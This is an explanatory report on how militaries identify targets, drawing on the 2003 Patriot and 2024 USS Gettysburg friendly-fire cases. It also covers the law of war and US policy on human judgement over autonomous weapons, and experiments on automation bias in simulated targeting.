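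Other systems use fixed criteria and apply the label to any object that meets all of them, whatever the base rate. The Patriot missile system worked this way in 2003.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Friendly fire remains common enough that American forces lost aircraft to it twice in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es in March. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reported that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 there in December, and the full investigation is not finished. Older cases are much better documented publicly.

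During the invasion of Iraq, the task of the US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

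A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the service's inquiry, reports that the Patriot display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

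Several faults combined to produce the wrong label. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder also had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked it before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that it responded to any IFF interrogation during the flight. Crews had procedures for flying without IFF but could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

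The battery might still have recognised the aircraft through Mode 1, a second, unencrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought this picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also thought the system would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's path was about to change.

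The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and the inquiry did not treat them as careless. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms.

The Patriot used the absence of an IFF reply as one of the features for classifying an object as a hostile missile. A crew member who saw the missile symbol and then took the missing reply as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

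The base rate made a missing IFF reply even weaker evidence of an enemy. The Defense Science Board compared the nine ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly objects to one enemy. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 20 failed to reply and no enemy ever replied, a missing reply would be 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend (a likelihood ratio of 20). There would still be 200 friends that failed to reply for each enemy that did not reply. The board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had actually performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises.

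The two mistaken engagements amount to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 US Patriot engagements because enemy missiles were so rare. None of the 11 was against a real anti-radiation missile.

The F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier from central Iraq on 2 April when a Patriot battery mistook it for a ballistic missile. According to Central Command's summary, given in a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the battery notified the Information Coordination Center, the headquarters that directed the air defences. The centre also designated the jet's path as a missile track. This second identification added no evidence if the centre relied on the battery's own data.

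Investigators differ on how far to blame the machine, the crews or the people who prepared both. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), while the British inquiry named eight contributory factors. Hawley points out that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. Hawley also faults the reliance on rote drills in training and the placement of inexperienced people in key positions. Twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

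*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts more weight on how the Army bought and developed the system. It argues that the malfunction came from poor contact between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and that a better organisational culture would not have prevented it. The two explanations are largely compatible. Better software would have produced fewer false missile detections, and a crew that knew about the fault would have had reason to doubt the rest.

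The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, sharing more of the air picture and giving operators more control over the system. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor helps identify aircraft without relying on a transponder, but only if both the pilots and the missile crews know where it is.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea (shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members survived by ejecting before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, says the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

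The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group. Yemen's Houthi forces had just attacked the group with drones and cruise missiles, sooner than the crew expected, so a real missile was much more plausible than it had been for the Patriot battery. The ship had several means of recognising friendly aircraft, but most were in poor condition.

USS Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment failed intermittently. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, operators described old IFF information staying on the screen, replies not appearing, and replies that the system did not match to tracks on the network through which the group shares radar data. Failing to match a reply to a track is a fusion error, since an aircraft can answer correctly and still appear on the display without its answer. Link 16, the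 data link on which friendly aircraft report their own positions, had also deteriorated and had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

Silence on both IFF and Link 16 would have been strong evidence that an aircraft was not friendly if the equipment had been working. But faulty equipment on the ship could make friendly jets appear silent on both, and the silence would then mean very little. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. The investigation, quoted in Air Force Times, blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked. The faults that led the Gettysburg's crew to misread the silence were in their own ship, whereas the Tornado's hidden fault was in the aircraft's transponder.

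They were also wrong about the base rate, because observers on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone who believes this will assume that whatever is still in the air is not a friendly aircraft. The display had tagged the two jets "unknown", and press accounts of the heavily redacted investigation do not make clear how the first jet came to be treated as a cruise missile.

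People in the carrier group had few chances to find these problems beforehand. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's strikes, according to The War Zone. An air-defence briefing for that night had not reached every unit. The captain was surprised to learn that strike jets had been newly assigned to defend the group against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

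The investigation held the captain chiefly responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigation found the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and contrary to the information available as a whole. The investigation also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to speak up and relying too much on the ship's technology. The captain lost his command in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

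Correct information did not stop the engagement quickly either. At 11:25 p.m., the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and someone on the radio told the ship to stop shooting. The officer running the group's watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire, according to Air Force Times.

The Navy later found that the IFF matching problem affected other ships as well as the Gettysburg. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system since the shootdown, a senior officer told The War Zone, and has begun 15 training initiatives.

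## When law and policy require a human to confirm a target

In the example of vehicles crossing the brigade's sector, a drone's flag and one independent observer together left a 61% chance that a vehicle was a rocket launcher. No treaty sets a percentage at which an attack becomes lawful. The law of war governs how hard people must try to establish what a target is, what they must assume if doubt remains, and when they must call off an attack. Governments add their own policies, which differ mainly over whether a person must check each target or need only decide where and when a weapon may search.

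### The duties to verify, to resolve doubt and to cancel

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A staff with a spare drone and half an hour would have to look at the orchard again, whereas a crew with a missile one minute away may have no second source to consult. The duty is to make the effort, so a strike on the wrong object does not by itself prove a breach.

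Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. This would protect the farmhouse beside the orchard but not clearly the lorry under netting, though Article 50 would still cover the two people beside the lorry. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops.

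Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. This rule applies to planners and also to gunners and pilots, such as the helicopter crews at Uruzgan who stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Turkey have not, but they are still bound by rules of customary law, which arise from the general practice of states. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the duty to verify is one of these rules, relying on a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The same study lists the duty to cancel as a customary rule,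 but in a weaker form that requires each side only to do everything feasible to cancel an attack.

The presumption of civilian status is less settled outside the treaty. The ICRC study discusses doubt but has no separate rule on it, and the Pentagon for years denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual*, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

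None of these rules mentions machines or expressly requires a person to confirm each target. Some lawyers and governments argue that this requirement follows from the duty to verify targets. Whether they are right depends on when somebody "selects" a target and whether people can finish verifying it before a weapon finds it.

### What it means to select a target

An operator who sends a munition to hit one chosen launcher must verify that launcher before launch, as with any other weapon. If the operator instead sends the munition to search ten square kilometres for any launcher, there is no particular launcher to verify before launch. The ICRC holds that the operator must still fulfil the whole duty to verify before launch. Sari argues that the operator cannot, because the duty applies to the actual object the weapon will hit and continues until the weapon has found it.

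This argument is based on how armed forces choose targets. In NATO's deliberate targeting, the alliance's governing council first approves broad sets of targets. Staffs then propose candidates, check the intelligence behind them, and confirm that attacking each one would be lawful. The commander approves some of the remaining candidates in order of priority, and a crew must positively identify each target before firing. "Selection" covers all of these steps. An autonomous weapon performs only a late part of the process, by comparing what its sensors detect with a profile that people wrote, so neither the people nor the machine selects the target alone.

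Verification also has several parts, of which Sari distinguishes four: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and picking out the particular object to be attacked. For the munition hunting launchers, lawyers can settle in advance that an enemy rocket launcher is a military objective. Testers can measure how often the software mistakes other vehicles for launchers in the conditions they tried. But only the weapon can gather the final sensor data and pick out one vehicle, unless it sends a picture back to a person.

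Leaving verification open after launch makes it harder to apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who doesn't know which launcher the weapon will attack can't know whether a farmhouse stands beside it. Sari points out that a commander can complete the proportionality assessment at activation only if verification is already complete. The commander can make the assessment easier by choosing a small area and a short time, after checking that a strike on a launcher anywhere inside the area would be proportionate, which is far easier in a desert than in a town.

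The ICRC also maintains that people may never delegate a legal assessment to a machine. This rule is hard to apply once lawyers have approved a profile of lawful targets. A weapon that matches a vehicle to the profile has in effect classified it as a lawful target, although the weapon has done no legal reasoning.

Diplomats and lawyers use "identify" just as loosely. Sari finds five meanings in the international talks on autonomous weapons:

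- detecting that something is there;
- confirming that an object is the one a person already chose;
- matching an object to a stored profile;
- writing that profile before launch;
- classifying an object as a lawful target.

Two officials can agree that "a human identifies the target" even though one means that a person looks at the vehicle and the other means that a person wrote the target profile. Anyone drafting an order, contract or statute needs to state which act the person must perform.

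### How certain is positive identification?

Most crews work to the standard of positive identification. NATO doctrine, as Sari quotes it, defines this as recognition that gives "reasonable certainty" that an entity is a valid military objective. The rules-of-engagement card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 used nearly the same words.

Neither text gives a percentage, so they don't settle whether 61% or 92% is enough. Both require the crew to be reasonably sure of the target's legal status as well as its type. An analyst who correctly recognises a rifle has not positively identified an enemy fighter, since farmers and local police also carry rifles. At Uruzgan the operations centre logged 43 to 55 people as positively identified with weapons, but even an accurate entry would not have established their legal status.

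NATO expects crews to obtain positive identification by visual recognition, electronic sensors or any other available means. A crew may therefore identify a radar from its signal without anyone seeing it. Dynamic targeting allows less preparation, and US doctrine acknowledges that staffs might describe these targets in less detail before an attack. Commanders can set stricter rules for one operation, such as requiring two independent sources for any strike near houses, but governments rarely publish those rules.

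### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any attack. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. An official who decides where, when and against what to release an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgment to comply.

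*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by two outside academics, reports that American diplomats defend the vagueness as deliberate because the right amount of judgment depends on the system, the mission and the function within a weapon. A system defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time than a munition circling over a city. The article also reads the directive as requiring people to be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions, but the directive's text is looser. It defines one class of autonomous weapon by the operator's power to intervene, which implies that others may lack it. It does adopt a general principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

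The directive is more concrete about time and place. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a munition released over one valley for one hour should not attack in the next valley, or after the hour ends, without that input. The directive sets no maximum period or area, so a week-long search of a whole province would satisfy this clause if the commander intended it. It also has no specific rule for a lost communications link, although it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure.

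Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review, and the acquisition chief for the second. Before a weapon enters service, they must verify, among other things, that:

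- people can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual controls and training;
- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use;
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

If engineers substantially change the algorithms, or planners substantially change the targets or the environment, the weapon needs new approvals.

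Four groups of weapons can skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles and vessels without crews;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

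The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so an autonomous weapon that selects people to shoot at must go to the senior officials. Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the normal buying process.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. Congress has since legislated on the notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws.

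The directive's biggest gap is that it does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Software such as Maven can therefore propose a target for an ordinary guided bomb without triggering the senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's contributors would rather update the existing categories than overhaul them. Sari distinguishes decision-support software from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision comes between the software's output and any use of force.

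Evidence on how closely the Pentagon follows its own rules is also limited. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four reported that their project's requirements did not align with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach these tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The survey suggests that some project teams could struggle to meet the monitoring requirement in directive 3000.09. It does not show that any weapon breached the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

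### An overdue update and an unpublished doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had been reported by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it.

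The memorandum sets only general requirements for the update, which must ensure that the forces adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command and must fit a policy of adopting AI faster. AI systems have to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as allowing people to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. The memorandum neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could meet the definition of "controllable" without having people approve individual targets, because monitoring and correcting a system gives a person less power than having to approve a target first.

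NSPM-11 also rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance. The guidance had barred agencies from removing people from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

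By then the Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine, which it had last updated in September 2024. It approved the new edition in April 2026. This edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the 2018 edition is still the latest available to the public. Bloomberg journalists read the new edition and described it in a June article that NDTV republished.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from people initiating each action to AI doing so "with human monitoring". The person would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter also suggests that the speed of future war, and the AI of rival states, may require American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it does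 not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law of war.

The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes current practice, so it does not directly contradict the doctrine chapter, which is about the future. The Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. The Pentagon's statement can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes such older automated weapons.

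Doctrine guides commanders and staffs but does not repeal the directive, and a chapter about possible future systems does not authorise anyone to field one now. The chapter still gives officers and contractors an idea of what the Pentagon expects to need, at a time when the rules on human judgment are under revision.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could put the requirement for human judgment into law, so that a defense secretary could not change it alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would do so. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds more specific requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system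 must give them enough data to monitor it, and it must keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets.

The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban.

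Even this text does not require a person to approve every target. Supervision with the power to stop an attack is a weaker check than prior approval, but requiring it could still be demanding for some weapons, because a munition beyond radio contact can hardly send its operator monitoring data or receive an order to stop. The Senate committee otherwise urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent test office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

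The House version is much shorter on this subject. It instructs the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the department to decide what the new rules require.

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to its bill by 17 November. Committee staff from both chambers were working on a compromise, and Huber's column *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) described the negotiations as still under way on 28 November.

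If Congress does not enact a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both chambers in November and will then control the committees. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of the Senate language comes from, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so similar wording could return.

### Other governments and the Geneva talks

Britain, NATO and the United States use similar phrases. Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight" in its rules on AI, and its wider policy commits it to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain's use of the word "control" brings it closer to the many states that want a stricter international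 rule, but tying involvement to the context gives its commanders much the same latitude as the American "appropriate".

Russia opposes a new treaty and considers existing law sufficient. It accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control, which need not be direct. China distinguishes between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works with no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to fall into this category, so one with a working off switch would not. China can therefore sound as if it supports a ban while leaving most autonomous weapons under development unrestricted.

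The ICRC proposes the strictest rules. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. A weapon that finds and attacks military radars in an empty area could meet these conditions without a person approving each radar. None of the six positions would require a person to confirm every target in every attack.

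States have negotiated over these differences in a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgment at the group's March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute. The US delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already demands human judgment when forces distinguish, weigh and take precautions, that a fixed standard would hold back forces whose enemies ignore it, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. (The moral arguments for and against a human decision are a separate matter.)

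The American objection has some force, because a single rule for a ship's missile defence and a drone over a market would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone. But a flexible standard leaves each government to judge whether its own practice is "appropriate". According to the article, the flexible standard is useful but needs support from minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. These would give an investigator something definite to check without imposing a single threshold.

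The group also had trouble defining the weapons that its rules would cover. Some states wanted a broad definition to prevent loopholes, while others feared that it would cover homing missiles that forces already use lawfully. Sari recounts that the drafts moved between including weapons that perform only some of the listed functions and requiring all of them. The June 2026 draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the person operating them. A weapon can still meet this definition if people write its target profile, but not if they determine the specific target or group of targets. That boundary closely follows the American one between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it is similarly unclear when scattered targets no longer count as a group.

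In November 2026, the convention's review conference gave the negotiators a two-year mandate to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text even if most members wanted one. Until states agree on an instrument, forces have to rely on existing law and their own policies.

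### Invented cases

The cases below assume a US force working under customary law and the 2023 directive. "Required" means the law obliges a person to verify the specific target before the attack. "Expected" means no rule expressly requires a person to confirm the target, but a commander would struggle to comply with the law otherwise. "Left to the commander" means a person may lawfully activate the weapon without seeing each target, if the stated conditions are met.

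| Situation | Confirmation of each target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst finds the launcher in the orchard, and gunners fire a guided rocket at it | Required | People chose this object, so they must do everything feasible to verify it first |
| Software proposes 40 buildings, and an officer orders bombs on six | Required for all six | The officer decides on the attacks and keeps the duty to verify, whatever score the software gives |
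| A bus stops beside the confirmed launcher while a slow munition is on its way | Required again | The expected civilian harm has changed, and the crew must call off the attack if it would now be excessive and they can still stop it |
| Drones attack a tank formation that scouts selected, each drone choosing its own tank | Required for the formation, not for each tank | US policy allows an operator to select a specific group; if the tanks scatter, the drones may no longer be attacking that group |
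| A munition circles over a crowded town with orders to hit any rocket launcher | Expected | Civilian harm depends on where each launcher stands, which the commander cannot know at launch |
| An automatic gun at a base perimeter recognises people carrying rifles | Expected | Doubt favours civilian status, and the gun may not recognise surrender; an autonomous mode would also need senior review |
| A munition hunts for air-defence radars over empty desert for one hour | Left to the commander | The weapon must have passed senior review, and the commander must have good grounds to expect no civilians or civilian radars in the area |
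| A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles | Left to the commander | The weapon is exempt from senior review if it attacks only equipment and an operator can stop it; the crew must still keep friendly aircraft clear |

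## Whether the human check catches errors, and how to improve it

A rule that a person must confirm each target helps only if that person notices when a nomination is wrong. People are less likely to notice if they have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead them to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Some people have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers have looked for both in simulated targeting, and the results depend heavily on the task.

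### Experiments with the public

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people give up their own identification of a target. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with the symbol of a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random, but they heard at the start that it could make mistakes. The instructions also reminded them that an error could kill children.

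In a laboratory experiment, 135 people identified targets as enemy or ally, and they changed their answer in 58% of the cases where a robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72% on first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their answer in 67% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A humanlike appearance made little difference, as people still changed their answer 65% of the time when a plain machine showed its own in a text box. They were somewhat more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the other way round.

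Some of this deference was reasonable. The symbol had gone, so participants had nothing to check, and nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. In the laboratory, those who gave in to the robot had started out less confident than those who resisted it (49 against 66). Unlike the participants, a targeting officer can normally reopen the imagery. The experiment shows what people do when they are unsure and have no other evidence, which can happen in a busy headquarters, but its reversal rates do not predict those of trained analysts. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task was not very stressful and did not resemble military procedure.

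For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. An adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

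People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more. The experiment compared different people and trained nobody in AI, so it doesn't show what a short course would do. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

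### Experiments with cadets, trainee officers and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

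The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages are of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference.

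Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but the experiment could not isolate its effect. The cadets took the test three years after the public, and their advantage rests on only 20 mistakes. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 44% of rounds. This figure is a poor measure of aversion to the algorithm, because some participants may have distrusted it while others may have been confident in their first answer.

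Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia control a simulated remote gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 clips, most about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and these labels could be right or wrong. Other clips had no labels. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly.

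The trainees may have ignored the labels because they could see the object for themselves and knew the labels might be wrong. A study of 81 people could also miss a moderate effect. But the trainees' own judgement was far from perfect. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

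The largest military study comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers, though more detailed information removed the difference.

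This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. But a preference for human sources does not show that people would spot a false target from either source. If a fuller explanation makes people approve more of the machine's proposals, that helps only when the proposals are sound. Surveys of trust have the same limitation, because they measure attitudes and not whether people catch errors. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, for example, asked officers at two US war colleges what would make them trust AI.

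Together, the experiments suggest that people defer most when they cannot check the answer themselves, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. None reproduces a night shift with a commander waiting for an answer. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that developers' tests of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under stress and in a hierarchy.

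The experiments may also understate the problem when software is usually right. Participants in the public and cadet studies judged ten or twelve cases each, and about half the advice was wrong or random. A reviewer in a war might see hundreds of correct nominations before a false one. According to a 2016 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

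### Whether approval is enough

Witnesses at a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not give people control over decisions made with AI. One witness, Mysyshyn, argued that an approval button does not by itself show that a person is in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Another, Chapa, discussed audits and specialised training.

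A person can make every decision and still miss most of the errors, so the Pentagon's usual assurance that people decide does not show whether the human check catches them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (quoted in Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

A better argument for these systems is that trained staff with good tools make fewer mistakes than staff without them. The US Air Force has tested planning software in experiments called DASH. In the third, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Retired General Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can go through far more data than people can, Task & Purpose reports. Retired Lieutenant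 General David Deptula draws the line between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it.

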